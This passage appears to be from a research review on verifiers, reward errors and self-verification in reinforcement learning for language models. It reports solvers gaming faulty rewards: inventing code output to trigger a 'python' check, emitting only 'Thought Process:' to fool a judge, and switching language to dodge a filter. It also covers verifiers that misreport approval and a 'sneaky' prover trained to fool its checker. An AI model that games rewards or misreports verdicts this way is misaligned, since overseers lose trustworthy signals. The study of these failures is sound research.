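Even when the payoffs favour neither verdict, a reward can go wrong because the verifier makes mistakes, and the effect depends heavily on which mistakes it makes. If the errors are random, right solutions still earn more on average than wrong ones, by p − q in the notation of the first formulas. A verifier that passes 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones has a gap of 0.5, so the solver learns from it at about half the usual speed. The solver learns nothing if the gap is zero, and learns to produce wrong solutions if it is negative.

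Solvers can learn despite a lot of this noise, though how much varies by model. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500 when the rewards on 40% of its training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. In the same experiments, a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested reward errors that follow a pattern. They gave two small models long sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can compute the exact answer, and built specific faults into the program that set the reward.

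| Fault in the reward | Effect on the share of right answers |
|---|---|
| Random errors at rates up to 50% | Slower learning, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common maths format | Slower learning |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
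| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

False rejections were fairly harmless because a solver can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. Under the rule against English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to fool the language detector with repetitive English words.

False acceptances were worse because the solver learned to trigger them. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the study, clean training reached 85.6%, training with the "Certainly" fault reached 64.3%, and training with the "python" fault reached 0.6%. Under the "Certainly" fault, the solver opened its answer politely and then did the sum as usual, so it kept some of its ability. Under the "python" fault, it wrote code, invented the output, and gave the invented number as its answer.

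To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined conditional advantage as the average adjusted GRPO reward that answers containing a trigger would have earned under the true checker. A positive value means that the trigger tends to appear in right answers. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if their value was negative and to stalling if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value faded away because the true part of the reward discouraged them.

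The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how well training went. In one test, a faulty verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, above or below it. A second version used the same distance but accepted wrong answers on only one side. It made fewer errors at first, yet training went worse, probably because the reward pushed answers steadily in one direction.

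These faults were artificial, but model judges have faults that a solver can find in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept responses that opened like reasoning. After the solver was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". With a different judge, 5 of 10 training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

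Occasional use of a true checker repaired some of the damage. Where training had stalled, using the true checker once every ten steps brought the solver close to its normal level, though later than usual. The trigger still spread to nearly every answer, so the faulty checker accepted everything and the solver learned only from the steps that used the true checker. Collapse was harder to prevent. With the "python" fault, the steps between true checks damaged the solver's arithmetic, and only a true check every second step prevented the collapse, which saves a developer just half of the true checks.

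### Why majority votes can match true labels

Some self-made rewards work surprisingly well, including majority-vote training, even though it seems that this could only make a model more confident in what it already tends to answer. The model samples several answers to a problem, and the most common one is treated as correct. If five of eight attempts at the pump problem give four and a half hours and three give two hours, the five wrong answers get a reward of 1 and the three right ones get 0.

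Majority voting does better partly because most of the rewards can be right even when the label is wrong. Suppose 16 attempts at a hard problem are all wrong, and the most common answer appears twice. That answer becomes the label, so two attempts are wrongly rewarded, but the other 14 correctly get no reward. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

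Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found a second reason, which is that each training step applies the combined weight changes from hundreds of problems. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own rewards account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch they studied, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

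What counts, then, is whether the errors on different problems add up. If 256 problems each push the weights one unit in an unrelated direction, the pushes mostly cancel and the total is about 16 units, the square root of 256. If all push in the same direction, the total is 256. Correct rewards do share a direction, because the skills that help with one problem help with others. For errors that also share a direction, a larger batch can't remove the distortion, which settles at

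remaining distortion = ε × (size of errors ÷ size of correct signal) × √(alignment of errors ÷ alignment of correct signal)

where ε is the share of problems with a wrong label and alignment is the average similarity in direction between the changes from two problems. If the errors have no alignment, the distortion vanishes however large ε is.

Wilson and colleagues measured this by recording the weight change each answer would cause, then computing the combined update under different rewards for the same answers. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A similarity of 1 means the update points in the same direction as the update from training on true labels, and −1 means the opposite direction. Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error.

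| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Similarity to the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, about 20% reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, about 20% reversed by length of answer | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels, about 30% reversed at random | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| True labels, about 30% reversed by length of answer | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | – | 0.90 |
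| Length of answer alone | – | −0.42 |

Reversing rewards by length marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. Random and patterned errors had completely different effects, even though both reversed 20% of rewards. In all five Qwen and Llama models tested, errors from majority voting had effects like those of random errors. These errors were specific to single problems, whereas a reward for confidence favours the same kind of answer on every problem.

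This finding fits the faults that Egashira and colleagues built. A checker that accepts any answer with "python" in it makes the same error on every problem, so the errors reinforce one another. In both studies, a faulty reward does little harm if its errors are unrelated to anything the solver tends to write across many problems. A model judging its own solutions is unlikely to meet this condition, because its leniency towards its own style or false beliefs will recur from problem to problem. Evidence that models pass their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes suggests that such errors are common. Wilson and colleagues likewise expect majority voting to fail where a misconception is widespread.

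### What happens over longer runs

The match between majority votes and true labels holds for single training steps but doesn't guarantee the same result at the end of training. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 20 steps with each reward, then took the most common of 64 answers to each MATH500 problem. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority voting and to 84.5% with true labels. Over the nine steps where they compared successive updates, the errors of majority voting also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

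Longer runs can end in collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with majority-vote rewards. The model improved for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, as it converged on a single output. Uniform answers earn the full majority-vote reward whether or not they are right, much as an always-yes verifier does. Only models specialised in mathematics trained successfully this way, and rewarding a model's own confidence led to collapse in every setting. In a run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising.

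Shared weights may drive this collapse as well as the early success. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to coupling between problems and derives a threshold for the number of training problems. As Bottman and Oblomkov summarise the argument, with more problems, the model's answers to any single problem become uniform more slowly, but a tendency that the problems have in common grows just as fast. Training on a large set can therefore collapse where training on a small one would not. That would help explain why majority voting often works when a model trains briefly on a small set of test questions, and why Gupta and Joshi found that it breaks down by about 1,000 steps on full training sets.

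A small number of true labels can help if they go to the right problems. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested an idealised method that spent its labels mostly on problems where the majority answer was wrong, which substantially eased the collapse. In a similar experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, targeted labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but labels for a random 20% did not. Formal proof can also serve as an outside check. When training accepted a majority answer only after Lean had verified a proof of it, one model averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% for training on true labels.

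## Does judging learned on checkable problems carry over to other subjects?

Most of the safeguards that keep a model's verdicts on its own solutions reliable need some true labels, and in most subjects no program can supply them. Developers would like to train a verifier in mathematics and programming, where labels are easy to get, and then use it in medicine, law or history. Reports that verification "generalises" can mean any of three things.

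| Claim | Labels from the new subject in training? | Right answers in the new subject? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe carries over | Yes | Yes | Training a new verifier on medical questions with an answer key |
| The verifier carries over | No | Yes | Using a verifier trained on mathematics to judge medical answers |
| The verifier works without right answers | No | No | Using that verifier to judge an essay or a piece of advice |

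Evidence that the training recipe works when repeated in a new subject is weak evidence that a verifier trained in one subject will work in another. Repeating the recipe requires the developer to collect new labels in every subject, while a verifier that carried over would work without them. Essays and advice pose a further problem, because they often have no agreed answer to compare a verifier's verdicts with, and without one nobody can measure its error rates.

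### Repeating the recipe with new labels

There is good evidence that the same training recipe works in other subjects. V1 trained a model to judge programs with labels from test suites, and Wu and Raghunathan got their large gains on science questions with the recipe they had used for mathematics. Some developers still train separate judges for different kinds of task. For example, the system in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) judges mathematics, logic and science answers with models that compare them with a reference, and judges search tasks with a model trained on preferences between pairs of answers.

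Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, took college exam questions from 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics, and removed the answer options so that the solver had to write its own answer. Simple matching rules grade such answers badly, so they trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to imitate the verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 160,000 answers to mathematics and exam questions. A 7-billion-parameter solver's score on the exam questions rose from 15.0% to 24.2% with a matching rule as the reward, and to 31.2% with the trained judge.

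The judge also helped on two question sets that were not part of its training. Solvers trained with it scored 39.8% and 44.0%, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% for solvers trained with the matching rule. But this only partly shows that a verifier's skill carries over, because the judge always compares the last step of the solution with a reference answer, which is much easier than deciding without a reference whether an answer is right. The 72-billion-parameter model that taught the judge also graded the final results, though its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

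Even skill at matching answers may not carry over. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter solver with rewards from General-Verifier, a small model built to compare answers with references. When the training problems had short answers, mostly numbers, General-Verifier worked about as well as OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, and the solver's average score over eight benchmarks rose from 13.3% to 29.9%. When the answers were matrices, equations and other complex expressions, training with General-Verifier lowered the score to 9.5%, while training with GPT-OSS-120B raised it to 31.8%.

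### Replacing the answer key within mathematics

The same study contains the strongest case for a trained judge that needs no reference answer. Aggarwal and colleagues call their method RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. It works as follows:

1. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 solver writes 16 answers to each training problem, and GPT-OSS-120B labels each answer right or wrong.
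2. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learns to judge these answers. It trains with GRPO on 18,774 examples, an even mix of right and wrong.
3. The solver practises on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a matching program cannot reliably check. The trained judge supplies the reward without seeing a reference answer.

The table shows the solver's accuracy after training with this judge and with each of several others, on five mathematics competitions and a set of physics problems that OpenAI's o3 graded.

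| Judge that supplied the reward | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (solver before training) | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Best of three reward models that output only a score | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to judge | 37.8% | 15.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 43.4% | 18.8% |

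The best result, 43.4%, also beats the 39.6% that the same solver reached with ordinary RLVR on problems that a program can check. So within mathematics, a strong judge can replace the answer key. But training the judge contributed little, since the solver already gained 6.7 of the 8.2 points with the untrained 32-billion-parameter model as judge. Most of the other 1.5 points come from one competition, the 2024 Harvard–MIT tournament, and without it the trained judge's advantage shrinks to about 0.3 points.

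The judge's new skill also did not carry over from one solver to another, even within the same subject. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter judge on answers by either a Llama model or a larger Qwen model. Both trained judges improved on answers like those in their training, but the small solver reached 41.1% with the first and 40.4% with the second, slightly less than with the untrained judge.

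Self-verification did even worse. The 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own answers usefully when only prompted, but training it on those answers barely changed its judging accuracy and did not help the solver. The same training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by about 10 points. The researchers conclude that the judge has to be considerably more capable than the solver.

The physics result shows that solving skill carried over to a new subject, but it doesn't show the same for judging. The solver practised only on mathematics and then did better on physics, while the judge never rewarded a physics answer. Physics may not have been new to the judge either, since its training problems came partly from a collection that includes physics. The physics scores are also a poor guide to how good a judge is, because the prompted 1.7-billion-parameter judge led to a better score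 than the two much larger prompted judges.

### Solving gains spread unevenly

A solver can improve in a subject even when it gets no reward for answers in that subject. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, tested how far such gains spread. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing either the prompts or the reward. Some runs used a checker that compares answers with references. Others used a reward model trained on human preferences, which scores whole responses without reference answers. The open-ended column shows how often a language model preferred the trained model's responses to a baseline's, adjusted for length.

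| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects | Checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
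| Conversations | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on conversations improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics with a checker left the model far behind on open-ended requests. A language model, Qwen2-72B, graded the responses to those requests. When Yin and colleagues regraded three of the runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, all the scores fell, but conversation training still led mathematics training, by 21.9% to 8.9%.

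The top and bottom rows of the table show that a solver's improvement in a new subject is not good evidence that the verifier can judge that subject. A reward model trained without any mathematics answer keys produced a gain of 7.6 points on MATH500 while scoring only conversations. A direct test of a verifier has to score its verdicts.

### A mathematics verifier judges code and facts

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *AgentV-RL*, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 verifier only on mathematics. The verifier checks each solution twice, once from the problem forward to the answer and once from the answer back to the problem's conditions. Each time, it lists the points to check and works through them one by one, and it can run short Python programs. The model learned this procedure from about 15,000 worked examples, then trained with GRPO on 50,000 more examples, using the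 same reward as Heimdall.

The researchers then had it judge answers by another model, Qwen3-8B, in two new areas, competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) and factual questions that require combining several pieces of information (HotpotQA). A HotpotQA question might require finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Verifier | LiveCodeBench | HotpotQA |
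|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 14 billion parameters | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 50.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics | 70.9% | 66.0% |

This is the best direct evidence that a verifier can carry over to another subject, but tools may account for part of the result. The verifier could run Python code in the programming test, which made it close to a test suite, and could search the web in the factual test. It is unclear whether the other verifiers had the same tools. In mathematics, the researchers tested the new verifier with and without tools. When the verifier chose among 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem, accuracy rose from 72.4% with the original model to 77.4% with the new verifier and no tools, and to 79.0% with Python. They did not run this comparison in the new areas, where looking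 up a fact or running a program might matter much more.

The accuracy figures also don't show how many of the answers were right. Giving every answer the same verdict, whichever of "correct" and "incorrect" is right more often, would score at least 50%. The original model's 40.0% on HotpotQA was therefore worse than this baseline, and the trained verifier's 66.0% might not be far above it. Its three-point lead over Mistral Small, on 150 questions, could easily be chance.

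Earlier results without tools are mixed. The verifier that Sareen and colleagues trained on mathematics helped choose answers to graduate physics questions, but the largest RISE model judged answers to university science and mathematics problems less accurately than it would have by rejecting every one. GenRM's gains carried over from grade-school to harder mathematics, which is a change in difficulty but not in subject.

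### Confident errors outside familiar subjects

The strongest evidence against carry-over is about what a model relies on when it judges itself. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, and tested each model on topics it had not trained on. The models made each prediction before answering, without writing out any reasoning.

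For each question, the researchers read off the probability that the original model gave to each option. Its accuracy is the probability of the right option. They also computed its output consistency, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ ln M, where H = −(sum over the options of p × ln p)

M is the number of options and p is the probability of each one. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. It does not depend on which option is right, as these examples with four options show.

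| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Training raised the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. But what their confidence reflected depended on the subject. On new arithmetic problems, which were very similar to the training problems, the confidence of one 9-billion-parameter Qwen model correlated almost perfectly with its accuracy (0.99). On new medical topics, its confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81).

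The same model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many medical questions that it reliably got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, although its true accuracy was often far lower. A warning would be most useful on these questions, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time and sampling more answers would not expose the error.

The result was the same when the subject changed completely. For models trained on arithmetic, predictions tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the prediction tracked consistency. The models also learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

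Yax and colleagues explain this by noting that a model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth. It can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and may have no internal way to tell them apart. In a familiar subject, the model can also learn from the labels which kinds of question it gets wrong, but that knowledge helps little in other subjects.

The study does not test verifiers directly, because its models predicted their accuracy on a question without reading a solution. A verifier can work through the steps and may find a contradiction, such as the impossible answer to the pump problem, that a model relying on its sense of certainty would miss. The finding applies most clearly to factual questions, which have few steps to check. It also fits the results on medical images, where models that solved a question again usually repeated their error or reached a compatible answer.

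### Help on one benchmark, harm on another

Judging skill can also fail to carry over without any sign of this in the training scores. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) used two Gemini models, without further training, to score smaller models' answers to questions about images. Each smaller model wrote four answers to each question and then trained with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. Lin ran this on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, and on MMMU, which covers 30 subjects. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for one pair of models on MathVista and averaged over six pairs on MMMU.

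| Test | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Questions also used in training | +9.6 | +3.5 |
| New questions | +8.0 | −1.4 |
| New questions, after training on correct preferences | Not reported | +0.8 |
| New questions, after training only on answers the verifier rated highly | Not reported | +1.0 |

Accuracy rose on the MMMU questions used in training but fell by 1.4 points on new questions, a drop that a developer checking only the training questions would have missed. Even training on preferences from the answer key raised accuracy on new questions by just 0.8 points, so most of what the models learned did not apply beyond the training questions. The verifier's mistakes were only part of the problem, lowering accuracy by roughly 2.2 points compared with training on the answer key. There were only 200 new questions, so the 1.4-point drop is about three questions.

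A more direct measure of the verifier's reliability is how closely the weight changes from training on its preferences match those from training on correct preferences, on the scale Wilson and colleagues used for majority votes. For the same pair of models, the match was 0.76 on MathVista and 0.29 on MMMU. Keeping only the preferences whose preferred answer had a high absolute score raised the MMMU figure to 0.42 and improved accuracy on new questions for all six pairs over using every preference.

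These results show that a verifier's success on one benchmark is not a reason to trust it on another, so reusing a verifier is risky. They don't rule out that trained judging skill carries over, because the Gemini verifiers were only prompted.

### Tasks with no right answer

For RLLM's open-ended tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues used the untrained Qwen3-1.7B as the judge, so the results don't show whether a judge trained on mathematics works where there is no right answer. They prompted the model to compare pairs of its own responses to 1,000 real user requests and score each response from 0 to 10. After training on these scores, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, with GPT-4o as the grader. Training with a conventional reward model based on human preferences led to 43.0%. On the creative writing part of another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the win rate rose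 from 6.9% to 14.7%, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

A prompted model can supply a useful reward for open-ended tasks, at least as judged by another language model. The researchers expect training the judge to help further, but leave this for future work. None of these results show that practice at judging mathematics makes a model better at judging open-ended writing.

Without a right answer, a judge needs another standard. Checklists like those of Dash and colleagues turn parts of a task into yes-or-no questions, although someone still has to choose questions that matter. *CARE-RL* (2026) instructs the model to consider plausibility, consistency and how well a response expresses uncertainty when judging such tasks without an outside check. These standards are sensible, but a confident false belief can be both plausible and consistent, and the findings of Yax and colleagues suggest that a model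 will often miss such a belief.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the technology news site The Decoder reported that the company was relying increasingly on reinforcement learning, and especially on a "universal verifier" that automatically rates quality. OpenAI confirms in its description of GPT-5 that it trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning. It is unclear from the name alone whether the "universal verifier" would be one verifier that carries over between subjects or a method that OpenAI repeats with new labels or references in each.

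### An experiment that could decide

To test decisively whether a verifier's judgment carries over, researchers would train a capable model to judge solutions only in mathematics, programming and logic, where answers can be checked. They would then have it judge its own and other models' answers in subjects such as medicine, law and history. At least two experts would label each answer independently. The researchers would keep these labels hidden until they had recorded every verdict, and then compare the two.

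The trained verifier's score would mean little without the right comparisons.

| Comparison | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| The same model before training, with the same prompt and tools | The effect of training from the effect of the procedure and the tools |
| The trained verifier without tools | Its own judgement from what it can run or look up |
| A copy trained on labels from the new subject | What carries over from what new labels could still add |
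| A rule that accepts any answer the solver gives nearly every time | Checking an answer from measuring consistency |

The researchers should also count confident errors separately. They could have the solver answer each question 16 times and call a wrong answer confident if it appears at least 14 times. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 answers are right, 400 are scattered errors and 100 are confident errors. One verifier judges answers by how consistently the solver gives them, and another checks the reasoning.

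| Verifier | Right answers passed (of 500) | Scattered errors passed (of 400) | Confident errors passed (of 100) | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows consistency | 475 | 40 | 95 | 84% |
| Checks the reasoning | 450 | 80 | 30 | 84% |

Both verifiers are 84% accurate, but one of them passes nearly every confident error. Neither an overall score nor separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection would show this difference, since the two verifiers pass similar shares of all wrong answers (27% and 22%).

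Measuring the false acceptance rate on confident errors to within about five percentage points would take roughly 400 such errors per subject. If one answer in ten is a confident error, as in this example, experts would have to label about 4,000 answers per subject. They could reduce the work by labelling all the answers that the solver repeats nearly every time and only a small sample of the rest.

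The trained verifier's judging skill would have carried over if, with the same tools, it accepted clearly fewer confident errors than the untrained model did, without rejecting many more right answers. If it improved only on scattered errors, it might just have become better at measuring the solver's uncertainty, which a developer can already estimate by sampling several answers and counting how often they agree.

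## Could a self-verifying model supervise work that people cannot check?

The hope that trained verifiers could supervise advanced AI rests on an argument in four steps:

1. People label solutions to problems that are easy enough for them to judge.
2. A model learns from these labels to judge such solutions.
3. Its skill extends to harder problems, for which nobody supplies labels.
4. Its verdicts then filter work that people cannot check, or serve as rewards for training on it.

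The first two steps work well wherever an automatic checker or a patient expert can supply labels. The third step is the weak one, and it resembles applying a verifier to a new subject, except that the problems get harder instead of the subject changing.

People may fail to check work for several reasons, and the reason determines how much depends on the third step.

| Why people do not check the work | Example | How people could still measure the verifier's errors |
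|---|---|---|
| There is too much of it | Millions of sampled answers in a training run | Grade a random sample |
| Each piece takes an expert too long | A proof hundreds of pages long | Grade a few pieces at great expense |
| No expert can tell right from wrong | A strategy whose effects will take decades to appear | No direct way |

If experts can grade a sample of the harder work, they can find out whether the verifier's skill extends to it. If no expert can grade it, a developer has to trust the verifier based on how well it did on easier work.

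### Training on easy problems, judging hard ones

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports the first clear test of the third step. The researchers used MATH, a collection of competition problems rated from level 1 to level 5. They trained on solutions and answers for the easier problems, levels 1 to 3, but used only the questions for levels 4 and 5, as though nobody could grade the answers. The solvers and verifiers were built on Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The verifier learned to score each step of a solution and, in some versions, the final answer too.

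The researchers first used the verifier's scores to weight votes among the solver's answers. With 1,024 solutions to each problem, the 34-billion-parameter solver got 52.5% of MATH500 right. A plain majority vote over 256 solutions, by a solver trained on the same easy problems, reached 46.0% at best. These figures cover all five difficulty levels, but Sun and colleagues report that the verifier's advantage over plain voting was larger on the hard problems.

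They then used the verifier's scores as a reward for the 7-billion-parameter solver. They ran this experiment twice, once with GPT-4 solutions whose steps people had labelled and once with ChatGPT solutions whose steps were labelled automatically. The table shows accuracy on the easy and hard levels of MATH500.

| Solver's training | First run, easy | First run, hard | Second run, easy | Second run, hard |
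|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems with the answer key | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Or reinforcement learning on all problems, with the verifier's scores as well | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

On the hard levels, the full method gained 2.7 points in the first run and 1.1 in the second, or roughly seven and three more problems solved out of the approximately 260 hard problems in MATH500. Most of the gain in the first run came from practice on easy problems with an answer key, and the verifier added only about two problems in each run. With a different algorithm, DPO, the solver did just as well in the second run when it never practised on hard problems (16.0%). When it practised on them with the verifier as the only source of reward, its accuracy on the hard levels fell to 10.7%,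 below where it had started.

A better sign is that the best of these solvers, trained on solutions only to easy problems, solved 16.0% of the hard ones, compared with 13.7% for a solver fine-tuned on solutions from all five levels. The method also helped in programming. The researchers trained a verifier on introductory problems and had it choose among 16 programs that a 34-billion-parameter solver wrote for each problem. On 300 problems of the kind found in job interviews, 10.7% of the chosen programs passed every test, compared with 3.3% of single attempts. On 100 competition problems, the figures were 3% and 0%.

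So a verifier's skill can extend somewhat beyond the labelled problems it trained on. But the researchers could measure the gains only because people could still grade the hard levels, and every test of this kind has the same limit. Levels 3 and 4 are also similar. Both consist of school competition problems with short answers, and a solver probably makes similar mistakes on both. A proof that no mathematician can follow might contain kinds of error that never appear in easy problems.

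### Errors that solver and verifier share

A verifier adds nothing when it misses the same errors that the solver makes. This is the main reason to doubt the third step for self-verification, where one set of weights fills both roles.

Lu and colleagues' comparison of 37 models suggests that the problem gets worse as models become better solvers. More accurate solvers more often accepted wrong solutions written by themselves or by models from their own family, though they accepted wrong solutions from other families slightly less often. Verifiers from other families brought the largest gains, and stronger solvers gained no more from judging themselves than weaker ones did. To look for a cause, the researchers converted solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar two models' solutions were. Even across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers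 accepted more wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more alike.

A model might favour its own style whether its answers are right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this for their six medical image models with 1,200 answers, half of them right. Each model preferred its own answers to some degree, and on average the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger when the answer was wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). This is worse for supervision than an equal preference would be, because it raises false acceptances more than correct ones. The gap varied widely between models. It was 26 points for Gemma 4, while Phi-4's preference was 7 points stronger when the answer was right. The interval excluded zero for only three of the six models.

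The same researchers found a partial remedy that needs no second model. When the model accepts an answer, it solves the question again without seeing that answer. If the two answers conflict, the model turns the conflict into one narrow question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on. A fresh session answers only that question, without seeing either answer. Another step then matches the observation to one of the two answers, presented in random order, and keeps the original acceptance only if the observation matches the original answer.

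This procedure falsely accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative method. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers, was only 61.2%, where guessing gives 50%. In a verify-and-refine loop, it mainly kept average accuracy from falling. Accuracy stayed at about 41% over five rounds, but fell to 38.6% with ordinary self-verification.

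Song (2026) looked for shared errors in longer documents. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Either a fresh Claude session or a model from another company then searched for the 150 errors.

| Two reviews of every piece | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
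| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

Of the 85 errors that the mixed pair found, only 35 turned up in both reviews. But the reviews were not independent either. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, so if the chance of spotting each error had been unrelated, the pair should have found about

150 × (1 − (1 − 56/150) × (1 − 64/150)) ≈ 96

Both models missed 65 errors, when independence predicts 54. Some planted errors were probably hard for any reviewer.

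It is also unclear whether Claude's partner helped because it was a different model or because it was a better reviewer. On the pieces that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing itself. The results also varied between runs, with mixed pairs finding 44.7–56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews finding 30.0–42.7%. An automatic matcher decided which errors a review had found, and Song did not check its accuracy by hand.

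Developers had trained few if any of these models specifically to verify their own work, so the results show how large the problem is without such training, but not how much training can reduce it. Joint training addresses the problem directly by rewarding the model for rejecting its own latest mistakes, and PAG's larger model learned to reject most of them on competition problems. But that reward requires labels, and no published experiment has measured whether the model would also reject its mistakes on problems that nobody can label.

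### Making solutions easier to check

A verifier can approve a wrong solution because it fails to detect the fault, which is an error, or because it outputs "correct" despite some internal sign of the fault, which is a misreport. Bottman and Oblomkov found such signs inside models that approved nearly everything. Better checking reduces errors, but misreports need a different remedy, a better incentive to report faults.

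One way to reduce errors is to change the solutions, so that a weaker checker can follow them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A prover is a solver whose solution also has to convince a verifier. The researchers used a larger and a smaller model from the GPT-4 family as solver and verifier, and trained them on grade-school math problems in repeated rounds:

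1. The verifier learns from correctness labels to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Its examples come from the solvers of all earlier rounds.
2. The solver trains with reinforcement learning in one of two roles, chosen at random. In the "helpful" role it earns most for a right solution that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role it earns most for a wrong solution that the verifier finds convincing.
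3. The next round begins, and the verifier trains on the latest tricks.

On the pump problem, a helpful solver would get the highest reward for answering two hours with steps that the verifier accepts, while a sneaky solver would get the highest reward for getting the verifier to accept four and a half hours.

The researchers define success as completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful solver's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them all. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any solver of the same kind could write. They prove that both conditions hold exactly when the game has a stable outcome in which the verifier commits first and the solver gives its best response. The proof assumes solvers that can produce any solution at all, so it guarantees nothing about real networks, and the researchers aimed only for an approximation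 in their experiments.

Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solver got more problems right. Kirchner and colleagues also asked human judges to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, the judges became more accurate on the helpful solver's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky solver's. The solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for hurried people to check, which is some evidence that a weak verifier can stand in for a human one. Solvers trained only for right answers wrote solutions that the judges found hard to assess.

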